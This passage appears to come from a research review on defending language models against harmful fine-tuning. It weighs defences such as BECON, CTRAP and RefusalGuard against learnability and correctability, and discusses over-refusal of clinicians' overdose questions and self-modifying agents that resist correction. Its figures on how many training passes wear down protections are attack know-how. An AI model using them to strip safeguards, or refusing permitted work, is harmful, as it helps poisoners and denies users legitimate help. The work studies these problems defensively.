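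The BECON model was therefore probably better able to learn mathematics from the start than the ordinary model. The ordinary model may have been a weak baseline, because its safety training used about 5,000 harmful requests with safe responses but no harmless requests.

The $p = 0$ results give little evidence that BECON helps a model keep its refusals. Before fine-tuning, the harmful score was 0.81 for the ordinary model and 0.67 for BECON. Training on clean mathematics raised both by about 1.2 points. This training hardly eroded the ordinary model's refusals, so a defence had little room to help.

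Results were similar for other models and tasks at $p = 0.2$. Nguyen and colleagues also used SST2, where the model classifies sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and AGNEWS, where it sorts news articles into four categories. Across three tasks and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, BECON had the lowest harmful score in eight of the nine combinations and was more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning in all nine. On the newer Qwen3-4B, it had the lowest harmful scores but lost about a point of accuracy on AGNEWS.

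### BECON with separate copies

For the open-weight setting, Nguyen and colleagues trained one copy of the defended Llama-2-7B on only harmful examples. The table shows how its harmful score rose with the number of passes over the data.

| Defence | 5 passes | 10 passes | 20 passes | 50 passes | 100 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | 42.63 | 50.64 | 54.51 | 55.08 | 54.94 |
| RepNoise | 13.02 | 16.31 | 15.74 | 43.35 | 55.79 |
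| Booster | 1.43 | 2.58 | 24.32 | 48.78 | 51.93 |
| BECON | 1.00 | 3.43 | 27.47 | 50.21 | 52.50 |

BECON's harmful score rose from 3.43 after 10 passes to 52.50 after 100, when all four defences were within four points of one another. Larger training steps weakened the protection in a similar way. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it. Booster did about as well as BECON in this test, although BECON had clearly beaten it with mixed data, so test design can change how defences rank.

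This comparison has no undefended model, so it doesn't show how many extra passes an attacker needs because of BECON. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) includes that baseline for other training runs. All 72 runs on defended models made the model more harmful than it was at release, and in most of them harm rose during the first pass, as it did without a defence. In one set of runs on Llama-3.1, six defended models finished with harm scores between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model.

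Nguyen and colleagues trained another copy of the BECON model on each harmless task. Dividing its accuracy by that of a model without BECON gives a simple measure of learnability:

| Task | Accuracy without BECON | Accuracy with BECON | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 93.90% | 93.50% | 1.00 |
| AGNEWS | 84.10% | 88.47% | 1.05 |
| GSM8K | 18.17% | 15.97% | 0.88 |

The defended model learned the two classification tasks at least about as well as the original, but its accuracy on mathematics was 2.2 points lower, a relative loss of 12%. The mathematics result is uncertain because Nguyen and colleagues used one random seed for the open-weight experiments, and the standard error of a difference like this on a test of 1,000 questions would be about 1.7 points.

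The result also depends on which model counts as undefended. The 18.17% is the score of the non-immunized, or base, model. In the mixed experiments, the model with ordinary safety training reached only 12.23% on clean mathematics, and BECON's learnability against that baseline is 1.31. The safety-trained baseline is the right one for a developer who intends to release a safety-trained model anyway, because it shows what BECON adds. The base model is better for measuring what a user loses to safety training and BECON together. On these figures, ordinary safety training lowered the mathematics score more than BECON did.

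Any loss of learnability matters more because it affects every hospital that trains the model, while a poisoner can wear down the protection by training for longer. People who never train the model are affected too. With BECON, accuracy fell from 76.3% to 71.7% on a set of easier science questions, and from 59.0% to 55.3% on a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage.

Nguyen and colleagues trained on harmless tasks for 20 passes over the data by default. BECON's harmful score was 3.43 after 10 passes of harmful training and 27 after 20. The 0.88 for mathematics should therefore be compared with the 27, though the match is only approximate because the datasets differ.

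### Defences that make the model collapse

Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CTRAP*, took a more drastic approach and built a model that stops working if someone trains it on harmful data. During safety training, their program simulates one step of harmful fine-tuning. It then adjusts the model so that this step would push it towards answering everything with the word "error". In symbols, it looks for parameters $\theta$ that minimise

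$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}(\theta) \;+\; \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{collapse}}\big(\theta - \alpha \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}(\theta)\big)$$

Minimizing $\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}$ trains the model to give ordinary safe and helpful replies. The expression in the large brackets is the model after one harmful training step of size $\alpha$, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{collapse}}$ is low if that model would predict "error" in ordinary conversations. The weight $\lambda$ sets the strength of the trap. Harmless training should not trigger the trap as long as it moves the model in different directions from harmful training.

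Yi and colleagues ran harmful-only, mixed and harmless-only training on Llama-2-7B, Qwen-2-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The harmful scores below are averages over the harmful-only and mixed attacks, and the accuracies come from harmless-only training.

| Defence | Harmful score | SST2 | AGNEWS | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 25 | 93.0% | 85.6% | 40.7% |
| RepNoise | 23 | 91.6% | 85.9% | 41.1% |
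| CTRAP | 4 | 93.7% | 84.9% | 40.7% |

RepNoise barely affected learning on average but gave little protection. CTRAP protected the models much better with almost no average loss of accuracy, which is the strongest evidence here that a defence can resist harmful training while allowing harmless training. The effects on accuracy varied somewhat between models. RepNoise lowered Llama-2-7B's GSM8K accuracy from 10.9% to 8.7%, a learnability of 0.80, but raised Qwen's. CTRAP lowered Qwen's accuracy from 60.5% to 57.5% and raised Gemma's.

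Yi and colleagues' main results for mixed data include harmful scores but not task accuracy. This omission matters particularly for CTRAP. If a few examples in a hospital's notes resembled harmful ones, training on them might trigger the trap and ruin the assistant, and the damage would not be visible from the harmful score.

SDD could have a similar side effect. Hossain and colleagues describe it as training a model to answer harmful prompts with fluent but irrelevant text, so that later harmful training also damages the model's general abilities. CLAMP is instead meant to keep harmful training from making much progress even over thousands of steps, according to *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*. Both methods need the same test of whether their defenses against harmful training can also interfere with harmless training.

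### Keeping refusals while learning

Harmless fine-tuning can erode refusals much more than fine-tuning on mathematics did in the BECON experiments. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) notes that attack success often rises sharply after harmless fine-tuning, sometimes peaking after only 100 examples.

One case in *SafeTune* (2026) is close to the hospital's. Training a small Llama model on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors produced a helpful clinical assistant, but the share of harmful requests it refused fell from 87.0% to 57.5%. Its score on a set of medical exam questions also fell slightly, from 52.5% to 50.6%. The exam score showed no learning even though the model's manner with patients had changed, so an evaluator has to test what the training was supposed to teach.

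Repairing such a model is also risky. A carefully adjusted correction to the weights restored refusals of harmful requests to 72.0% and left the exam score at 50.0%. In a separate run, the same type of correction at full strength left refusals at only 13.5% and the exam score at 20.7%.

Medical training doesn't always have this effect. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), which tests medical safety in Japanese conversations, compared two Qwen3 models with versions that other developers had trained further on medicine. Safety scores fell from 5.60 to 4.50 for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 6.40 to 4.85 for the 32-billion-parameter model. But *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that one family of medical models was consistently safer than the models it was trained from, while three others were less safe. The training data and method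 evidently matter, so a hospital can't infer how much safety its own assistant has retained from results for somebody else's.

Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, designed a way to fine-tune a model without disturbing its refusals. Their method first finds a small set of directions linked to refusal in the original model. It leaves the weights alone and learns an edit $\delta$ to some of the activations, with a penalty on any part of the edit that lies along those directions:

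$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, \lVert P\delta \rVert^2$$

Here $P$ keeps only the part of $\delta$ along the refusal directions, so the model can still change freely in every other direction. The training program averages the penalty over the edited tokens and sums it over the edited layers.

The table compares RefusalGuard with an ordinary low-rank adapter when Llama-3.1-8B is trained on three harmless datasets: GSM8K, medical exam questions from MedQA, and general instructions from OpenOrca. Attack success is the average over three sets of harmful prompts.

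| Harmless training | Attack success, adapter | Attack success, RefusalGuard | Task accuracy, adapter | Task accuracy, RefusalGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 36% | 4% | 81.0% | 79.3% |
| MedQA | 35% | 5% | 79.2% | 77.5% |
| OpenOrca | 37% | 5% | 82.7% | 80.4% |

RefusalGuard kept most refusals but lost about two points of accuracy. The accuracy columns matter because the hypothetical Model C would also have kept its refusals. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) similarly guards against over-refusal by reporting attack success alongside the share of harmless prompts that the model does not refuse.

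Varying the penalty shows the trade-off more directly. Before training, attacks on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 7% of the time. Training with no penalty raised this to 41% and gave a utility score of 0.781. A weak penalty ($\lambda = 0.05$) lowered attack success to 17% and reduced utility by only 0.005. A penalty ten times as strong returned attack success to 7%, but utility fell to 0.749. Most of the erosion could therefore be prevented with little loss of utility, but preventing the rest reduced utility much more. The run without a penalty is also a fairer baseline than the adapter, which changes the model in a different way and so may differ from RefusalGuard for reasons unrelated to the penalty.

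The method protects refusals only if the person training the model uses it. A hospital might do so, and a fine-tuning service could apply it for every customer, but a poisoner who has the weights would leave it out. The method looks promising for fine-tuning services. When Asif and Amiri trained the model on ten harmful examples, attacks succeeded about 70% of the time with the adapter and at most 2% with RefusalGuard. However, accuracy on GSM8K was nine points lower with RefusalGuard, a much larger gap than after harmless training.

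### How much can these tasks reveal?

SST2 accuracy barely distinguishes one defence from another, so a high score is weak evidence that a protected model can still learn new tasks. In Nguyen and colleagues' mixed experiments, five methods on three models all scored between 91.7% and 94.8% on SST2. On GSM8K, the same five methods ranged from 9.2% to 16.3% on Llama-2-7B alone. When Yi and colleagues varied the strength of CTRAP's trap, the harmful score ranged from 2.2 to 12.2, while SST2 accuracy stayed between 91.3% and 92.9%.

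The ratio of final accuracies makes this problem worse. SST2 has two possible answers, so a model that guessed would score about 50%, and its learnability by this measure would still be 0.53. It is better to compare how much each model gained. If $A$ is the undefended model's accuracy and $A^*$ the defended model's, the measure becomes

$$\frac{A^*_{\text{after}} - A^*_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}}$$

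Comparing the models' gains requires testing both before training, and the BECON and RefusalGuard accuracy tables don't include those results. Comparing gains can give a very different result from comparing final accuracies. On MedQA, RefusalGuard reached 77.5% and the adapter 79.2%, a ratio of 0.98. If the model could already answer 60% of the questions before training, RefusalGuard achieved 91% of the adapter's gain, but if it could already answer 75%, RefusalGuard achieved only 60%. The two measures differ less when the model starts out badly, as it does on the kind of task that *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* recommends.

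The trainability condition also covers how quickly a model learns, but these experiments report accuracy only at the end of training. If an undefended model masters SST2 in 2 passes through the data and a defended one needs 10, their scores would be the same after 20. A hospital might accept the 8 extra passes, but the slowdown would still matter for judging the defence. If the defence slows a poisoner and a hospital equally, it is simply making the model hard to train. Evaluators could detect this with little extra compute by testing both models several times during training and counting the steps each needs to reach a chosen score.

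The range of models is narrow too. The BECON, CTRAP and RefusalGuard experiments all use Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, none with more than 14 billion parameters. Researchers also tend to reuse one another's tasks. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026), a retention study, follows earlier papers in using SST2, AGNEWS and GSM8K, though it adds medical questions, general instructions and a Mistral model. Shared tasks make defences easier to compare, but researchers may end up choosing designs that happen to suit tasks such as classifying film reviews and solving school mathematics problems.

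### Harmless tasks close to the refused subject

Some of the hospital's codes are for poisonings and overdoses. To learn them, the assistant has to train on notes about patients who took dangerous amounts of a drug. This is benign fine-tuning, because the notes are harmless and the hospital isn't asking the assistant to answer anything it used to refuse. But the notes share much of their vocabulary and subject matter with the requests the assistant must keep refusing.

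A defence could pass every test described so far and still fail on benign tasks related to the harmful capability, such as the poisoning codes. Even *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* defines benign adaptability in terms of unrelated tasks, so its requirement doesn't cover these. That is a reasonable place to start, since a defence that blocked unrelated tasks would be worthless to most users, but a hospital may be training the model specifically for the related ones.

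A short calculation shows why closeness matters. Let $g_{\text{task}}$ be the gradient of the loss on the harmless task and $g_{\text{harm}}$ the gradient of the loss on harmful data. One small training step of size $\eta$ on the harmless task changes the harmful loss by about

$$\Delta \mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}} \approx -\eta\; g_{\text{task}} \cdot g_{\text{harm}}$$

For film reviews, the two gradients probably have little in common, so their product is near zero. If they point in similar directions for the poisoning codes, learning the codes also lowers the harmful loss, which makes the model more likely to help the poisoner. Retention then falls unless the defence prevents this.

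The effect on learning depends on how the defense intervenes. CTRAP is built to make the model collapse when training moves along $g_{\text{harm}}$, so a task close to the harmful one could partly trigger the collapse. BECON makes $g_{\text{harm}}$ small, which shrinks the product without necessarily shrinking $g_{\text{task}}$. The model could then learn the codes and keep its refusals, unless flattening the harmful loss also made it slower to learn anything about poisons. RefusalGuard would remove the part of what the model learns that lies along the refusal directions, and the effect on the task would depend on how large that part was. Its closest test to this task is MedQA, but Asif and Amiri report one accuracy for all the medical questions, so a failure confined to toxicology could go unnoticed.

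Filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data may also make some benign tasks harder to learn. Nothing in a filtered model resists training on medical codes for poisonings, but the model may have learned so little about poisons that it picks up the codes slowly. An evaluator could test all these approaches on tasks increasingly close to the dangerous material, such as film reviews, codes for broken bones and codes for poisonings. For each task, the evaluator would record the gain in accuracy and the remaining refusals in both the defended and undefended models.

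A model at first refuses some harmless tasks, so it can't learn them without giving up some refusals. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) investigates when teaching a model to answer these harmless requests also makes it answer harmful ones. For such tasks, a high retention score is good only if it counts the refusals the model should keep.

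## Can the safety rules themselves still be changed?

When a model is trained on diagnosis codes, it should keep its refusals only if the rules behind them are right. Developers sometimes revise their rules or discover that a model has learned one wrongly. They then need to change some refusals and leave the rest alone. The closest experiments start from ordinary models, so they provide only indirect evidence about models defended against attacks.

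### Three kinds of policy update

Let $R_{\text{old}}$ be the set of requests a model should refuse under the old rules and $R_{\text{new}}$ the set under the new ones. Adding a refusal makes the set larger ($R_{\text{old}} \subset R_{\text{new}}$), and removing a mistaken refusal makes it smaller ($R_{\text{new}} \subset R_{\text{old}}$). Changing the criterion for refusing adds some requests and removes others, so neither set contains the other.

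The hospital's assistant could need any of these. The table shows what an evaluator would have to check in each case.

| Policy update | Example | Answers that should change | Answers that should stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a refusal | Decline questions about secretly sedating someone | These questions, now refused | Ordinary questions about sedatives, still answered |
| Remove a mistaken refusal | Tell clinicians how much of a drug is an overdose | Clinicians' questions, now answered | Requests for help with a poisoning, still refused |
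| Change the criterion | Refuse by likely use instead of by subject | Clinicians' dose questions, now answered; questions about hiding a poisoning that mention no dose, now refused | Clear cases on both sides |

A developer needs to be more precise when removing a safety rule than when adding one, at least on dangerous subjects, because a removal that goes too far makes the model help a poisoner, while an overly broad addition makes it refuse some harmless questions about sedatives.

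Developers may need to remove a refusal even when the written rule hasn't changed. For example, the rules may always have allowed clinicians' questions about overdoses, but the model may have learned to refuse them. Correcting the model takes the same training as it would if the rule had changed.

### Published rules do change

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public document describing how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI announced a revision on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, ten weeks after the previous version. The revised document organises its guidance around five values. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI added guidance on supporting human oversight and correction, and dropped most of its detailed rules on style. It also moved the principle on controlling side effects to user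 level, where a user can explicitly override it.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi compared the two versions and found the document's red lines unchanged. These changes are not mainly about refusing dangerous requests. An earlier revision came closer to loosening refusals. In *sharing the latest model spec*, OpenAI embraced "intellectual freedom", the idea that AI should let people explore and debate without arbitrary restrictions. OpenAI also intended the document to cover every reason its models should refuse, so any other refusal is a mistake by the company's own standard.

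Editing the document doesn't change a model until someone trains the new rules into it. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI said that its current models do not yet fully reflect the October version and that it is exploring new training methods. Copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded will keep the old rules.

Hardening only the most stable rules, such as the red lines, would help, but it wouldn't prevent the overdose problem. Even if a rule against helping poisoners never changes, developers will still need to correct the model's mistakes about which questions fall under it.

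### Why removing a refusal is the hard case

In supervised fine-tuning, a prompt $x$ with a target answer $y$ changes the parameters $\theta$ according to the gradient

$$g = -\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The formula does not depend on who is training the model or why, so a developer and a poisoner who train on the same question and answer produce the same update, as in the quadratic example.

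A defence can tell a legitimate removal of a safety rule from an attack only by its content, which a poisoner can copy, or by proof of authority, such as a cryptographic key. A legitimate addition is easier to tell from an attack because it trains the model to refuse, which is the opposite of what an attacker wants.

Removal can be difficult even without a defence. To preserve the refusals that should stay, a developer mixes harmful prompts with refusals into the training data. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* shows how these examples can work against the correction. For an overdose question $x$, let $y'$ be a refusal and $y$ a helpful answer. The model's preference for refusing is

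$$m = \log p_\theta(y' \mid x) - \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Let $g'$ be the gradient that would teach the refusal, $g$ the one that would teach the answer, and $\bar g$ the average gradient from the harmful examples. A small training step of size $\eta$ on the harmful examples changes the preference by about

$$\Delta m \approx \eta\, (g' - g)\cdot \bar g$$

If $\bar g$ points more in the direction of $g'$ than of $g$, each step on the harmful examples pushes the model back towards refusing the overdose question. The developer could give those examples less weight, but this might also make the model less likely to refuse poisoners.

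### Repairing over-refusal by fine-tuning

The same paper proposes a repair called GOAL. It trains on harmful prompts, ordinary harmless prompts and harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. The program first finds the few directions in parameter space that carry most of the gradient from the harmful prompts. When it trains the model to answer a wrongly refused prompt, it removes the part of that gradient along those directions. If $P$ projects onto them, the program uses $(I-P)g$ instead of $g$. A small step then reduces the error on that prompt by about

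$$\eta\, \lVert (I-P)\,g \rVert^2$$

The correction can therefore work as long as part of the gradient lies outside the refusal directions. GOAL also trains the model to represent harmful and wrongly refused prompts differently. It improved over-refusal scores by up to 14% and safety scores by up to 1.2%, in relative terms, over the second-best method in each case.

This suggests one way a defended model might remain correctable. If a defence hardened mainly the directions that GOAL avoids, a developer could correct the model through the others. But an attacker could try the same projection when training on harmful answers. Testing the projection with both kinds of training on a defended model would show whether the less hardened directions help the developer more than the attacker.

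Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, trace over-refusal to cues in the training data. A model trained to refuse harmful requests also learns to refuse in response to harmless wording that appears in them. For the hospital, the word "overdose" could be such a cue. Their remedy accounts for these cues during safety training, while the developer still controls the whole process. *Just Enough Shifts* (2025) instead uses targeted fine-tuning of internal representations to repair models that have already had safety training. Such repairs are evidence that mistaken refusals can be removed selectively from ordinary models. Defended models need a separate test because their developers have tried to make refusals harder to train away.

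### Elasticity

Some researchers argue that all language models resist safety training. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call the effect elasticity: after further training, a model tends to return to the behaviour it learned from its original text. They explain it by the amounts of data involved. Suppose the original text $D_1$ is $k$ times as large as the safety training data $D_2$, and someone then trains on a small new dataset. If $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ measure how poorly the model fits $D_1$ and $D_2$, and $l$ is the size of the new dataset relative to $D_2$, then

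$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\, \frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right)$$

The fit to the safety data worsens roughly $k$ times as fast as the fit to the original text, and $k$ is very large. The derivation treats a model as a program for compressing data and assumes a particular statistical distribution for each dataset, which Ji and colleagues call its main theoretical limitation.

They tested the idea in two ways. In one, they saved three successive versions of a model during fine-tuning, then trained earlier versions on the outputs of later ones, and later versions on the outputs of earlier ones. Training later versions on earlier outputs produced a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets. The gap ranged from almost nothing (0.1719 against 0.1721) to substantial (0.2268 against 0.3229). Loss is an imperfect measure of difficulty here, since it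 also depends on how predictable each version's outputs are.

In the other experiment, which is closer to an attack, Ji and colleagues trained two models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe conversations, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safe training started safer but deteriorated faster and ended up less safe. The initial deterioration was faster in larger models and in models that had learned from more text.

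Elasticity pulls a model back towards its behaviour before safety training, when it had not been taught to refuse. Despite the paper's title, this is almost the opposite of a defended model resisting correction. Removing a refusal mostly goes along with the pull, while adding one goes against it. Mistaken refusals may therefore be easy to remove from an ordinary model, but warranted ones may be lost at the same time. A defence tries to counteract the pull, which may make mistaken refusals harder to remove.

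*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the idea to single training examples. It argues that a safety-trained model is most likely to revert when trained on examples whose target answers differ greatly from what it would predict. An answer to a question the model firmly refuses is such an example. A developer who left these examples out to protect the other refusals would therefore also leave out the correction.

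### Adding rules to a guardrail model

The most direct test of a policy update uses a guardrail model, a separate model that checks whether text breaks a set of rules. In *BABELSAFE*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) extracted rules from 17 policy documents, including laws and guidelines, and used them to build a safety benchmark in 13 language settings. They then trained BabelGuard, a 7-billion-parameter guardrail model that can read the relevant rules along with the text it is checking.

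To imitate a change in the law, they held back a random 10% of the rules and trained the model on the rest. They then trained it on the missing rules, plus about five examples for each old rule so that it would not forget them. The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of violations the model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct (1 is perfect). "Disguised requests" hide a violation in professional or bureaucratic language.

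| Rules tested | Simple requests | Disguised requests | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back rules, before the update, rule not shown | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| Held-back rules, before the update, rule shown | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| Held-back rules, after the update | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Old rules, after the update | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.66 |

The model learned the new rules as well as the old ones. Showing it a rule it had never trained on raised the average score from 0.61 to 0.75, and the update raised it to about 0.85. Zhao and colleagues compared old and new rules only after the update, so the figures don't show whether the model got slightly worse on the old rules.

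Zhao and colleagues did not test withdrawing a rule. After training, BabelGuard still caught 98% of violations in simple requests when it was shown no rules. So if a hospital dropped a rule from the list, the model would probably still mark many of the same requests as unsafe, and the hospital would have to retrain it. Their test also doesn't cover defended models, since the researchers started from an ordinary language model and used ordinary fine-tuning.

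### Training a model from a written policy

Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyAlign*, train the model that answers users. Their method needs only a written policy, which is often available long before anyone has collected good training examples. A strong language model reads the policy and writes requests that would break it. The method then uses two copies of the model being trained. One copy, the teacher, sees the policy in its prompt, and the other, the student, does not. The student writes a response, and training moves its predictions towards those of the teacher:

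$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \text{KL}\big(p_{\text{student}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, p_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}, C)\big)\right]$$

Here $C$ is the policy, $x$ the request and $y_{<t}$ the part of the response written so far. The loss is zero when the two copies make the same predictions, so the student learns to behave as if it had read the policy. To save compute, the program trains on the requests where the policy makes the most difference.

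Wu and colleagues compared this with leaving the policy in the prompt. In the table, "attacks" are the adversarial requests in the Fortress benchmark, and the harmless prompts come from XSTest.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded: original / policy in prompt / trained | Harmless prompts answered: original / policy in prompt / trained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.4% / 9.4% / 7.4% | 92.0% / 68.8% / 90.0% |
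| Qwen2.5-7B | 61.0% / 43.2% / 15.4% | 94.4% / 85.2% / 88.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 46.4% / 16.6% / 7.2% | 96.4% / 82.4% / 90.4% |

Training took only 50 steps and gave better protection than the prompt, with fewer mistaken refusals. It also worked for a medical policy, lowering the 7-billion-parameter model's harmfulness score from 1.75 to 1.10 on a scale from 1 to 5, while its accuracy on medical exam questions fell from 58.9% to 57.3%. But compliance with harmless prompts fell by 2 to 6 points in the general tests, so each added policy may create mistaken refusals that someone later has to remove.

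PolicyAlign also starts from ordinary instruction-following models, and it trains only on requests the policy forbids. Wu and colleagues leave successive versions of a policy, and conflicts between policies, to future work. In principle, the method could remove a refusal if the developer wrote a more permissive policy and generated requests that the new policy allows. The loss would be large because the teacher would answer these requests and the student would refuse them.

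On a defended model, this could fail before training begins. The teacher is a copy of the same model, so if it refuses regardless of its prompt, it will refuse the clinicians' questions even when the prompt contains the new policy. Both copies then make similar predictions, and the student has nothing to learn. A developer could avoid this by using an undefended model as the teacher, but the student would still have to respond to the training.

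### Teachability

Neither paper was designed to measure how correctable a model is. Wang, Dorchen and Jin propose doing so in an ICML 2026 position paper, *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*. They consider AI agents that modify themselves, including how they learn. Such an agent might behave well in every test while becoming less responsive to correction. They call an agent teachable if it can still take in corrections, revised constraints and new goals after any series of changes its operators allow it to make.

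Two of the proposed tests would also work on a defended model. In a corrective-batch test, the evaluator trains the model on a fixed set of corrections and measures how much its outputs or internal representations change. In a counterfactual update test, the evaluator checks whether the model can unlearn or revise a chosen behaviour within a fixed number of examples and a fixed amount of computation.

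The corrective-batch test could mislead an evaluator if used alone, because a little training can change a fragile model a great deal without correcting it, for example by making it produce disconnected words. The counterfactual update test is better because it has a target. For the hospital, the evaluator could allow 200 training examples of clinicians' questions, then count how many new, differently worded questions the model answers and how many poison requests it still refuses. The new wording matters because, as Wang and colleagues point out, a model can learn a correction as an isolated exception without applying it more widely.

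A section called "Assessed Correctability" in a model's documentation would report the scores on both tests, evidence that the model can still adapt its safety-related concepts, and the size of any "plasticity reserve", meaning capacity for learning that ordinary training cannot use up. For self-modifying agents, it would also say whether the agent can edit the mechanism that approves its changes. A developer releasing a defended open-weight model could publish the scores and the evidence of adaptability immediately. A plasticity reserve is harder to offer with public weights, because a poisoner could also use it unless access required a secret.

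The paper's own evidence is a small study on an artificial classification task. Wang and colleagues stopped training one model at a fixed limit and let another train 2.4 times as far. Both ended with nearly the same accuracy (0.917 and 0.915). They then gave both models the same correction. Performance on held-out examples improved by 0.0050 (standard deviation 0.0039) for the model that stopped early and by 0.0044 (standard deviation 0.0033) for the other.

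This shows very little. The 12% relative drop is a difference of only 0.0006, about a sixth of a standard deviation. If the runs were independent, a difference that size would need about 290 runs of each model to reach two standard errors, though pairing the runs could reduce that number. The study also tested longer training rather than a defence, and didn't use a language model. Wang and colleagues present it as a toy illustration, and their case for testing correctability doesn't depend on it.

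Resistance to training can preserve bad behaviour as well as good, which is a better reason to test whether the safety rules can still be changed. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) used a tamper-resistance method to make an unwanted behaviour persist through training.

### Retraining from an undefended checkpoint

Only the final weights have to resist training, so a developer may not need to correct the defended model. It can keep a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, from before it applied the defence. When the overdose rule changes, it trains the new rule into that copy, applies the defence again and releases the result.

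This is a strong objection, and it largely resolves the question for a developer that runs the model on its own servers, because replacing the model once gives every user the corrected version. The developer still needs computation to apply the defence and has to test the model again, since a defence that worked on the old weights may work less well on the new ones. The developer also has to guard the checkpoint, because a thief would get a model without the protection.

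The objection is weaker for open weights, because the hospital doesn't have the undefended checkpoint and the developer can't publish it without also giving it to poisoners. The hospital has to wait for a new release, then retrain the assistant on its codes and repeat its checks. If the developer has abandoned the model or gone out of business, no new release will come. If the developer built the protection into the earliest training, an undefended checkpoint may never have existed.

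### Keeping the rules in a prompt or a filter

Another objection is that rules which may change don't belong in the weights, because a developer can edit a prompt or a separate filter in minutes. The BabelGuard results partly support this, since showing the model an unfamiliar rule produced more than half of the total improvement on the held-back rules.

Prompts are less reliable for the model that answers users. With the policy in the prompt, 43% of the Fortress attacks still succeeded against Qwen2.5-7B, and all three PolicyAlign models refused more harmless requests than they did after training on the same policy. A prompt can sometimes remove a refusal, as the protocol for replying to distressed users showed, but the model may not follow it. If a sentence in the prompt can switch off a refusal for clinicians, a poisoner who controls the prompt can write the same sentence.

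A filter can only add refusals, and it makes mistakes. BabelGuard wrongly flagged 19% of the harmless requests that mention dangerous subjects in professional language, such as a clinician's question about an overdose. A developer could instead train the model to be permissive and leave all the refusing to the filter. The rules would then be easy to tighten or loosen, but this works only where users can't remove the filter, which rules out releasing the model's weights.

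### If users can correct a model, they can attack it

The hardest objection to answer is that when weights are released, any method the hospital can use to correct the model is also available to a poisoner. On this view, low correctability is a necessary result of protection, and an evaluator shouldn't count it as a fault.

This is true when the correction and the attack need the same change to the model, but many corrections need a different one. Adding a refusal doesn't help an attacker, so a defence that also blocks additions makes the model harder to correct without a matching gain in security. A model may also refuse to explain how to kill a computer process because of the word "kill". Teaching it to answer removes a refusal, but the answers are harmless, and a poisoner gains only if the training also weakens other refusals.

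An evaluator can measure how far this happens by training the model only on the correction and counting how many harmful requests it newly answers. If the number stays near zero, the developer can let users make that correction at little risk. If training on clinicians' overdose questions also makes the model help poisoners, the developer has a reason to block the update, and should say so when releasing the model. An attacker can also continue training from the corrected model, so the evaluator should check whether the correction makes a later attack easier.

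A developer may reasonably accept that nobody can correct a released model's mistaken refusals about the most dangerous knowledge. This is harder to justify for everyday medicine, where mistaken refusals affect many more people and an attacker gains less from the answers.

### Who still needs a correctable model?

Correctability matters most to people who depend on weights they can't replace, such as the hospital or a company that has built a product on an open-weight model that its developer no longer maintains. It matters less to a developer that hosts its own model and has kept a good checkpoint, although a small correction would still take less work than repeating the whole defence. A fine-tuning service is in between. It can correct its base model from a checkpoint, but each customer would then have to repeat their own fine-tuning.

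The same difficulty would be more serious for the self-modifying agents that Wang and colleagues describe. An agent that keeps learning while it works soon differs from any saved copy. Its operators could go back to an old checkpoint, but they would lose everything the agent had learned since, including their own corrections.

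## Can the two sides be combined in one score?

An evaluator who ran all the tests described so far would have at least four numbers for each model: attack robustness, utility, learnability and correctability. A developer choosing between defences has to weigh these numbers against one another. Several research groups have combined measures into a single score, but their scores leave out correctability and mostly leave out learnability. Such a score can rank a model first even if nobody can retrain it.

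### Safety multiplied by capability

Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, measured how eleven open-weight models changed during harmful fine-tuning. Their benchmark tests dangerous knowledge rather than refusal. Safety is the share of WMDP's biosecurity questions that a model gets wrong, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. The score multiplies the two at each step $t$ of the attack and adds up the products over all $T$ steps:

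$$\text{TRI} = \int_0^T \text{Safety}(t) \times \text{Capability}(t)\; dt$$

Dahlgren and Muhamed call this the tamper resistance integral. They fine-tuned each model for 500 steps in four ways and estimated the integral from tests at the start and after every 100 steps. The published scores lie between 0 and 1, so they are evidently averages over the 500 steps.

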